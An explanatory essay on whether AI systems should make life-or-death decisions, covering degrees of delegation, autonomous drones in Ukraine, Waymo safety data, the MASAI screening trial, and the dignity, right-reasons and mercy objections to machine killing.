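# Whether AI should make life-or-death decisions, and how a society could decide

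## What counts as delegating a life-or-death decision to an AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI), software that derives its rules from large amounts of data, is now used in decisions that people's lives depend on. Armies fly drones that recognise targets by camera. Taxi companies run driverless cars. Hospitals use programs that estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, and health insurers use others to predict how long a patient will need care. In most of these uses, a person still makes the final choice. In some, a person only approves what the program proposes, and in a few, no person chooses at all.

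A life-or-death decision is a choice in a particular case that directly settles, or strongly affects, whether someone lives or dies. Firing a missile at a person settles it directly. An insurer's refusal to pay for another week of hospital care acts indirectly, but it can affect the outcome just as strongly. Delegating such a decision to an AI means letting the AI's output settle the case, either with no person choosing or with a person who only approves it.

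### The case and the rule

Suppose that a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and three patients who need it, and that a program supplies these (invented) estimates:

| Patient | Chance of survival with the bed | Chance without it | Further years of life if the patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 34 | 60% | 35% | 45 |
| Man, 58 | 80% | 60% | 22 |
| Woman, 71 | 70% | 20% | 13 |

A hospital decides a case when it chooses who gets the bed this afternoon, and sets a rule when it chooses how to rank patients. Different rules can lead to different choices from the same figures. If the bed goes to the patient most likely to survive with it, the man gets it. If it goes to the patient whose chance of survival it raises most, the woman of 71 gets it, because her chance rises by 50 percentage points, compared with 25 for the woman of 34 and 20 for the man. If the hospital counts expected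 years of life gained, the woman of 34 comes first, with about 11 years (0.25 × 45), compared with 6.5 for the woman of 71 and 4.4 for the man.

People always write or approve some rule, even when a machine decides each case. This was true before AI: since 2002, American transplant authorities have ranked most adults waiting for a liver by a score computed from blood tests, using a formula set by a committee. When a program is trained on past admissions, nobody writes the ranking rule, but people still choose the outcome it predicts and approve its use on the ward.

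When a rule is a short formula, controlling the rule is nearly all the control anyone needs, since anyone who does the sum gets the same answer. That is less true of a trained program, because its makers cannot list in advance what it will do with every patient, and the people who approved it may never have considered the kind of case that comes up. The more a rule leaves open, the more applying it amounts to a separate decision, so a human can have chosen the rule without having decided the case.

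### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) sorts tasks into four levels: the person works alone, the person leads and the AI assists, the AI leads and the person assists, or the AI does everything. For life-or-death decisions, it helps to divide the scale by what the machine's output does, and especially by what happens if the person in charge does nothing. The intensive-care bed could be allocated at any of the four levels.

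1. **The machine informs.** The program displays the survival estimates. The doctor on duty weighs them with whatever else she knows and picks a patient.
2. **The machine recommends.** The program displays a ranked list with the woman of 71 at the top. The bed stays empty until the doctor confirms the choice or makes another.
3. **The machine acts unless a person stops it.** The program assigns the bed and sends the transfer order to the ward. The doctor has five minutes to cancel, and if she is busy with another patient the order stands.
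4. **The machine acts alone.** The program assigns the bed and no one has the means or the authority to intervene in time.

An AI that recommends which patients to treat first, rather than only informing doctors, has to apply a rule for ranking them. Survival estimates don't produce a ranking until someone chooses whether to favor the best odds of survival, the largest gain from treatment, or the most years of life. A hospital that buys a ranking program therefore adopts the program's choice, whether or not its doctors notice. If the AI goes further and acts unless stopped, a doctor's inaction lets the decision through instead of holding it up.

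A program that only informs can still decide a case by omission. If a ward relies on alerts to find deteriorating patients, staff might not look at a patient who triggers no alert. A recommendation that a doctor confirms as a matter of routine is also effectively delegation, so it matters how carefully the doctor reviews it.

Military writers describe similar steps in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve an attack before it happens, a human on the loop watches and can stop it, and a human out of the loop can do neither. These phrases are common, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that they are not agreed legal categories.

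### What makes a weapon autonomous

The United States Department of Defense, in its Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2023 version of the directive, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override. The term therefore covers two degrees of delegation, in which the weapon either acts unless a person stops it or acts alone. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, cited in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike.

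Neither definition mentions AI. The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, finds radar transmitters by their signals and destroys them, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. How much is delegated depends on how an army uses a weapon, which the army can change without altering the hardware. The same analysis describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, while its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target.

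The difference between a case and a rule is also hard to write into a definition. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its example of such a group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. An order to destroy that formation concerns a single case, while an order to destroy any armoured vehicle in the area is a rule that the weapon applies to whatever it meets. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether they are still carrying out the operator's choice.

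A strike in Ukraine raised the same difficulty. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Russian operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall instead. If the station was the target, it can be said that people selected it and the drone only refined the aim. If the tanks were the target, software selected it, and with no radio link nobody could have called the attack off. The second reading fits the facts better, since the operators did not know which object the drone would attack. People still decided to attack a civilian petrol station, though neither they nor the software chose the three people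 who died.

The evidence for this account is good but not independent, since nearly all of it comes from Ukrainian officers and experts. Investigators found that the drones had no antennas and carried a cheap Nvidia minicomputer, whose unencrypted memory held terrain images and the types of object to attack. Reporters photographed the modules in two other recovered drones, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

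The evidence for earlier claims is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that autonomous quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in a one-off test in 2024. Ukrainian analysts concluded from wreckage that Russia's V2U drone, in use since early 2025, can select its own targets. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cites a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield. That report came too early to settle what the V2U has done since. Both armies routinely use "last-mile" guidance, in which a pilot picks the target and software steers the final stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

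### Where present uses stand

The degree of delegation can vary within a single field, such as warfare. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that drones with any autonomous function are a small share of the millions the two sides have deployed, though no reliable count exists. Earlier in the targeting process, software proposes targets to officers. Journalists have reported that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems generate and rank targets for human approval; the Israeli military rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. However, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine foresees systems in which "AI initiates actions with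 human monitoring", which would move AI from recommending actions to taking them unless a person intervenes.

The degree of delegation is easier to see on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can advise a car when a situation is unclear, but they cannot react in the half-second before a collision. Driver-assistance systems in private cars steer and brake while the driver watches, ready to take over.

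Medicine is harder to place, because the official degree of delegation may differ from the degree in practice. Some software warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and leaves the treatment to them. In insurance, patients' families have sued the American company UnitedHealth, alleging that a prediction tool in effect determined when elderly patients lost cover for nursing care. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but launch procedures are secret. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system to let a small crew launch a retaliatory strike if contact with the leadership broke off. Outsiders do not know its present state.

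| Use | Degree reached in 2026 | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones | Mostly, a pilot picks the target and software steers; acts alone in the Zaporizhzhia strike, as Kramer reports it | How many drones select their own targets |
| Military target lists | Recommends, in the accounts that Hindustan Times cites | How often officers reject a proposed target |
| Driverless taxis | Acts alone in traffic | How often remote advice changes what a car does |
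| Driver assistance | Acts unless the driver intervenes | How attentive drivers are |
| Medical triage | Informs or recommends | How often staff depart from the output |
| Insurance coverage | Informs or recommends, by insurers' own account | Whether staff in practice only approve |
| Nuclear launch | No disclosed use beyond informing | Most of the command procedure |

### Three questions that need separate answers

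People who argue about delegation often don't separate the questions of whether it is right, who is entitled to decide that, and by what procedure. A doctor may think that the ranking program should assign the bed but that the hospital's purchasing department had no right to arrange it. Two people who agree that the public should decide may disagree on whether it should do so through parliament, a referendum or a group of residents drawn by lot.

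A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 raised several of these questions at once. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the technology was not yet reliable enough and that people should make the final decision to use force. Better models may resolve the first objection, but the second might hold however reliable they become. Neither objection settles whether a supplier or a government should have the final say. Decision procedures can matter as much as these arguments. The states that discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, act by consensus, so individual countries can block what many others support, as Anews explains.

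### Accuracy and the standard it needs

Much of the argument for delegation rests on accuracy, the share of cases that a person or program gets right by a standard fixed beforehand. Tumour diagnosis has such a standard, because a laboratory can examine the tissue, and its finding does not depend on what the radiologist or the program said about the scan. If the program classifies 94 of 100 scans correctly and the radiologist 90, the program is more accurate, but someone who cares more about missed tumours than false alarms will want the two errors counted separately.

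In the intensive-care example, whether a patient survives is a fact, and a hospital can check its predictions by seeing whether, over many patients, about 70 per cent of those given a 70 per cent chance survive. This check is incomplete, because nobody sees how a patient who got the bed would have done without it, or how a patient who did not get it would have done with it. Who should get the bed cannot be checked this way, because no later event shows that the woman of 71 was the right choice. A program that always follows the largest-gain rule is always right by that rule, but for these three patients it is wrong by the other two. The hospital can adopt one rule as its standard and measure accuracy against it, but the result shows only how closely the program follows that rule, which gives people who reject the rule no reason to trust the program's choices.

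*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) calls decisions "high-subjectivity" when several outcomes may be equally valid, and gives resuscitation as an example. In the study, 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent to speak for them if they no longer could, then considered five scenarios in which their heart might stop. They agreed with the agent in 86.7 per cent of decisions. Research cited in the paper found that relatives and other human proxies misjudge patients' wishes in about a third of cases, but the two figures come from different tests, and 15 people is a small sample. In the experiment, participants' own answers showed whether the agent was right. Once a patient has lost the capacity to answer, nobody can check the agent this way, and what she said in a workshop may not be what she would want now.

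In war, too, an accuracy figure may cover only part of the decision. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that last-mile guidance raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. That rate measures how often a drone reaches the target its pilot picked, not whether the pilot should have picked it. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Investigators can often establish afterwards whether a vehicle was a tank. But experienced officers and lawyers can disagree about how many bystanders' deaths destroying a tank would justify, even when they have all the facts, and until they agree there is no standard for scoring a machine's judgement.

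## Why let the more accurate decider decide?

The case for delegation starts from the deaths that human error already causes. Suppose a hospital learns that a program would make half as many fatal mistakes as its doctors in a certain kind of decision, but still leaves the decision to the doctors. Some patients whom the program would have saved will die. Supporters of delegation hold that the hospital has wronged those patients, much as it would by keeping a surgeon whose patients died twice as often as a colleague's. Long custom would not excuse keeping the surgeon, and supporters see no reason why it should excuse passing over a more accurate program.

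When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, reporters can name her and ask what the software did, but nobody can say which of last year's road deaths driverless cars would have prevented. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of American state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* (2026) that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues more generally in *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms* that if lives are at stake and an algorithm makes human decisions less biased and less erratic, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong".

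A patient has this complaint only if the hospital knew, or should have known, that the program was better by a standard she could accept, and had no stronger reason to keep a person in charge. Some critics think the dignity of the person whose life is at stake is such a reason. However, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges objections based on the fact that a weapon isn't human.

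### Soldiers and robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), made the best-known military version of the argument. He expects robots to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is certain, while a frightened soldier might shoot too soon. Engineers can leave out anger and the wish for revenge. A robot could also combine data from more sensors than a person can, and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin also describes "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks it contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

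His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

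This is evidence that people fall short, but it does not show that a machine would do better. Arkin compares how soldiers have behaved with how robots might one day behave, and he says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. He lists telling combatants from civilians as an unsolved problem, and most of the other problems he lists depend on solving it. Removing emotions would also address only some of his reasons why people kill civilians. A robot without emotions would not kill from revenge or panic, but genocide and collective punishment are often ordered by commanders as policy, and an obedient robot could carry them out. In a later exchange Arkin called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", yet confined his proposal to specialised missions in high-intensity wars between states, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter.

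*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) goes further, arguing that a state must deploy autonomous weapons as soon as they follow the laws of war as well as remotely piloted drones do on average. Its reasons are that civilians would be no worse off and fewer soldiers would suffer psychological harm or carry guilt for killing.

### A tolerable level of risk

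The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think that adding up lives is not enough, because just-war theory does not let a benefit to some people justify violating the rights of others. Their paper *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) borrows its standard from engineering. No bridge can withstand every flood, so engineers build each one to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that morality or law requires, given what greater safety would cost and who would bear the risk. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller think the same can be true of a weapon that sometimes kills civilians by malfunction.

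They set two conditions. The civilians who face the weapon must run a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. To show why the total number of deaths cannot be the whole test, they take an example from the philosopher James Lenman and extend it. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, and a government can choose among several policies:

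| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Protect most people at the expense of a few | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Help everyone, but unequally | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Protecting most people at the expense of a few saves nine more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it makes the risk five times higher for a million people, who could reasonably object. Nobody could object on those grounds to the unequal policy that helps everyone. Simpson and Müller argue that a good enough autonomous weapon would resemble that policy, because the attacker's soldiers would leave the battlefield and face no risk, while civilians on the other side would face less risk than before.

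However, they treat those civilians as one group. A weapon might halve the average civilian's risk and still raise it for men who carry tools that look like rifles. For those men it would resemble the policy that Simpson and Müller reject, so a weapon has to pass the test for each group separately. It also has to pass in each place. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest. Similarly, a weapon that meets the standard underwater, where there are hardly any civilians, may fail it in a city. Simpson and Müller expected some autonomous weapons to pass, starting in places with few civilians, and concluded that governments should regulate them rather than ban them.

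### Bias and noise

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, distinguishes two kinds of error in judgment. Bias is error in one direction, as when doctors regularly underestimate the danger to a certain kind of patient. Noise is random variation, as when equally competent people decide similar cases differently, or one person does so on different days. The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023) compares the result to a lottery, because the outcome depends partly on which judge a person gets.

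Scatter in doctors' judgments can harm patients even when the errors average out to zero. If a patient's true risk of a heart attack is 10 per cent, and one doctor puts it at 5 per cent and another at 15, their average is right, but the patient may go home untreated after seeing the first doctor. A fixed algorithm removes this kind of error because it always gives the same answer when it receives the same data. This is less true of chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random and so can give different answers to the same question.

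Algorithms may also reduce bias. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Sunstein, 2023) uses comparisons with algorithms to show that doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack are biased in how they weigh current symptoms and demographic traits. Sunstein accepts that an algorithm can learn discrimination too, either from its data or because discrimination distorts the outcome it predicts. *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (Mills, 2023) agrees with much of the theory but argues that empirical and technical problems limit how far anyone can rely on it in practice. It therefore matters how well machines have done in actual use.

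### The evidence from roads, hospitals and war

The best independent evidence on driverless cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers in the same areas and years, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, the robotaxis covered about 50 million miles with no driver, and people drove about 222 billion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than people's in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but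 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own figures cover more driving. In 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injury or death (about 3, where the human rate predicts about 58). The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data and has put its methods through peer review. It says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

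Part of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several operators, found that nobody was aboard in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Crashes of driverless cars are less likely to injure someone than those of human-driven cars, and empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of that gap. Waymo responds that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 per cent less frequent, so empty cars probably explain some of the advantage but not most of it.

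The result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but a sober, careful driver can learn much less from it about whether she would be safer in a Waymo. Waymo's comparison also leaves out motorways and snow.

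In medicine, some of the strongest recent evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Researchers assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which a program first scored the images for risk. Most images then went to one radiologist and the highest-scoring ones to two. With the program, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. They recalled healthy women about equally often in both groups. In results from 2026, cancers found between screenings were no more common in the program group.

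The trial did not measure whether fewer women died, and some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Radiologists decided whom to recall, but the program decided whether a second radiologist looked at an image, which is a small but real delegation. MASAI is therefore good evidence for using AI alongside radiologists, but weaker evidence for replacing them.

No comparable public data exist for autonomous weapons. A fair test would count attacks by machines and by people under similar conditions and establish who died in each. The hit rates reported for drones with last-mile guidance are no substitute. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* proposes that opponents of a ban should have to show the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and that supporters should have to prove their other objections. By that standard, Arkin has not yet proven his case.

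### Who bears the errors

Where good data exist, we can use each decider's average accuracy to predict how many errors it will make, as long as future cases resemble past ones. We can't use it to predict who will suffer those errors. Suppose people make 10,000 life-or-death decisions a year and get 2 per cent fatally wrong, so 200 people die. A machine making the same decisions would get 1 per cent fatally wrong, so 100 would die. Now suppose that 80 of the machine's 100 errors would fall on a group of 1,000 people, perhaps because its training data included few people like them, while human errors fall evenly on everyone.

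| Who decides | Deaths in the group of 1,000 | Deaths among the other 9,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| The machine | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| People for the group, the machine for everyone else | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The machine halves the average risk, but it quadruples the group's risk to 8 per cent while cutting everyone else's from 2 per cent to about 0.2. Simpson and Müller's reasoning counts against this machine because it protects most people at the expense of a few. Dividing the cases between the two deciders works better than using either alone: only 40 people die, and no group is worse off than before. Someone who knew only the two averages would have no reason to try this. It works only if the group can be identified in advance, and the law may forbid sorting people by the trait that identifies it.

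Every kind of road user that Waymo reports on seems to have benefited. Injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians, 86 per cent for cyclists and 82 per cent for motorcyclists. These figures do not separate children from adults, or people in wheelchairs from other pedestrians, so a smaller group could still be worse off.

### When every decision fails at once

Human errors are mostly independent, because one doctor's lapse does not cause another's. A single program uses the same code for every decision, so the consistency that Sunstein values also means that a flaw recurs wherever the same conditions do. Suppose that the machine in the example has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault, such as a bad software update, that makes every decision fatally wrong. In a year with the fault, 10,000 people die instead of 100. The risk of this fault adds 0.01 × 9,900, or 99, expected deaths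 a year. The machine's expected total rises to 199, almost as many as the 200 deaths that people cause.

A good safety record might not reveal the danger. The machine has about a 90 per cent chance of running for ten years without the fault (0.99 to the tenth power), and all that time it would look twice as safe as people. The number of deaths depends heavily on how quickly someone notices the fault. If staff stop the machine after a day, the fault kills about 27 people, and expected deaths from the fault fall from 99 a year to about 0.3. Stopping it that quickly requires people who can recognise the fault, have the authority to stop the machine and can take over its work.

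A 1 per cent chance of total failure is an assumption, and real shared faults are usually milder. A headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service because its cars could not handle floods. Many cars had the same weakness, but the company could also withdraw them together. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) adds that people can often correct a problem they find in an algorithm in a way that may not be possible with human deciders. Humans can also share errors, as when thousands of doctors follow the same mistaken guideline.

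### False alarms and misses

Average accuracy also doesn't settle how to weigh false alarms against misses. American judges face this choice when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes how Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's. If the strictest judges jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could jail as many people as now and achieve a 75.8 per cent larger reduction in crime, or keep the present reduction and jail only 48.2 per cent as many people. The algorithm predicts equally well either way. Choosing between the two means deciding how much crime prevention justifies jailing people who would have done no harm.

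A weapon's more accurate setting can be the one that kills more civilians. A robot might meet 100 enemy fighters and 900 civilians. On a cautious setting, it fails to fire at 30 fighters and shoots 5 civilians, making 35 errors, for an accuracy of 96.5 per cent. On a more aggressive setting, it fails to fire at only 5 fighters but shoots 20 civilians, making 25 errors, for an accuracy of 97.5 per cent. Arkin expects robots to spare civilians because they can risk holding fire when in doubt, but that depends on the army choosing the cautious setting. An army that is losing soldiers to the fighters its robots fail to shoot has a strong reason to choose the aggressive setting, and could truthfully describe it as more accurate.

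## Are there reasons to keep a decision human that accuracy cannot outweigh?

Opponents of autonomous weapons have often argued that machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. That objection weakens as machines improve. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) observes that opponents increasingly rely on objections that hold no matter how capable the weapons become. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends this change of emphasis. It argues that if harm to civilians were the only problem, armies could use the weapons freely against soldiers.

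The clearest way to test such objections is to imagine a machine that makes no mistakes. It never misidentifies anyone, its predictions are as good as the evidence allows, and it always follows the rule that people have given it. People may still dispute the rule. Consider three cases in which such a machine acts alone:

- A weapon finds an enemy soldier, correctly identifies him as a lawful target and kills him.
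- A hospital program gives the last intensive-care bed to the woman of 71, because the hospital has chosen to favour the patient who gains most from treatment. The woman of 34 and the man of 58 go without.
- A driverless car cannot stop in time and must hit one of two pedestrians. Its software chooses which way to steer.

An objection to letting a machine decide is absolute if no number of lives saved could outweigh it. Any other objection only raises how accurate the machine must be, because it has to save enough lives to make up for what is lost when no person makes the decision.

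### Dignity

In a 2013 report for the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, made an absolute objection to letting autonomous weapons decide whom to kill. He asked whether this would still be wrong if the weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives overall. If so, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them. He argued that whoever takes a life must weigh what that life is worth and accept responsibility for ending it. A machine can do neither, because it has no morality and cannot die, so it should have no power to decide who dies, even among enemy fighters.

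The philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion in 2012 from the nature of law. Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) reports his argument that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation, and that justice requires a person to consider the evidence before anyone is killed. On this view, a killing that no person has considered is arbitrary even if the target is lawful. That matters because, as Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) points out, an enemy may lawfully kill soldiers at almost any time, so their right to life in war amounts to a right not to die arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely.

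The obvious reply is that a bomb cannot understand what a life is either. Sharkey considers three possible answers. The first is that all killing in war violates dignity. The second is that every weapon that causes extreme suffering does, including chemical weapons. The third is that a machine crosses a moral line when it selects people to kill without being able to value their lives. Only the third is specific to autonomous weapons.

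Defenders of the dignity objection can say that a person chose the bomb's target. But artillery crews often shell an area without knowing who is in it, and nobody weighs the lives of the particular soldiers who die there. Landmines explode under whoever steps on them. Heyns counts this lack of a human decision among the reasons for banning them, although their long record of maiming civilians could explain the ban by itself. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants autonomous weapons banned, is less troubled by modern anti-tank mines, which can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he says that such a mine "in a sense, chooses its target" but that it is hard to worry much about it. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* says that opponents have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons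 share, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity.

It is also unclear what dignity adds to other objections. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, objects to writers who treat every wrong as a violation of dignity. According to Sharkey, he reserves the word for a few basic rights of individuals, such as the right not to be severely humiliated. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by keeping them in constant dread, but remotely piloted drones can do the same. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, adds that asserting a threat to dignity assumes what opponents need to prove. A perfectly accurate weapon might even prevent some indignity. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that precise weapons that kill at once could spare soldiers the slow, degrading deaths that older weapons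 caused.

The dignity objection, apart from separate concerns about suffering, dread and the lack of anyone to blame, is that being killed by a machine is something like an insult. Heyns repeats a comparison with exterminating vermin. But a machine cannot hold anyone in contempt, so any contempt must come from the people who send it, and their attitude doesn't depend only on the weapon. A commander might study an enemy position for a week and then send an autonomous drone because jamming would cut a pilot's radio link. She would be taking the lives there more seriously than a gunner who shells a trench every hour out of routine. Dignity gives armies a reason not to kill carelessly, but the argument has not shown that killing by a machine is always worse than killing by a person.

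Some defenders of the dignity argument extend it far beyond war. The campaign Stop Killer Robots objects that machines process and sort people as code, and Sharkey quotes a later article in which Heyns warned against letting technology replace human decisions in general. Scarce medical care, such as an intensive-care bed, is a problem for this broader claim. In 2020 the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC used a weighted lottery to allocate a scarce Covid drug. A lottery cannot understand what a life is, yet many people think that drawing lots respects patients as equals. If they are right, it may sometimes be acceptable for something without that understanding to determine who gets the chance to live. The dignity argument is more plausible for deliberate killing, which neither hospitals nor carmakers are engaged in.

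### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a person who decides to kill should do so for the right reasons, as well as choosing the right target. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and kills only lawful targets, yet something seems wrong with sending him. They conclude that even a machine's correct decisions are morally deficient, because it has no reasons of its own.

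The comparison is imperfect because the machine has no reasons at all, rather than bad ones like the racist's. The three philosophers therefore add a soldier who follows the rules but feels nothing for the people he kills, and they find it troubling to send him too. This may be partly because we expect such a man to break the rules when nobody is watching, a danger that a machine that always follows them doesn't pose.

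A stronger reply is that the reasons can belong to the commander. A guided missile has no reasons either, but a commander who fires one to stop an attack on a village acts for a good reason. This reply works best when she has picked the target herself. If she orders a weapon to attack any armoured vehicle in a district, she has reasons for the order but may never have considered the particular crew the weapon kills.

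Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that motives matter more than results. Suppose a village must choose between the racist soldier, who never hits a civilian, and a kind soldier who mistakes one villager in fifty for a fighter. The villagers would have good reason to choose the racist. The importance of acting for the right reasons therefore raises the accuracy we should require of a machine, but perhaps not by much.

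In the hospital, the argument can even favour the machine. A doctor might give the bed to the woman of 71 because she resembles the doctor's mother. The hospital's rule requires the same choice, but the other families could rightly resent the doctor's reason for making it. The resemblance would not affect a program that follows the rule. The argument is weaker still in a crash, because a human driver has perhaps half a second and swerves by reflex, not for a reason, while the engineers who programmed the car had months to think about which way it should steer.

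### Mercy and exceptions

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell went out to shoot at enemy soldiers near Huesca. A half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not fire. He wrote that he was a poor shot and was thinking about getting back to his own lines, but that he also held his fire partly because a man holding up his trousers no longer looked like an enemy to him.

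The laws of war would have allowed Orwell to shoot but did not require him to. The argument from mercy is that good decision-makers sometimes spare people the rules allow them to harm, for reasons nobody could have listed beforehand. A machine that always follows its rule cannot do this, so replacing soldiers with such machines would remove a protection that legal accuracy does not measure. Heyns worries about machines built to meet the minimum standard set for soldiers but unable to exceed it.

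Engineers could try to program mercy. They could program a weapon to spare anyone who is half-dressed, but that would only be a better rule, and it might not cover the next unexpected case. They could also make the weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random. Few people would call that mercy, though it would spare more people than a soldier who spared one target in a hundred. Sparing people can also do harm, because a soldier who gets away may kill someone the next day.

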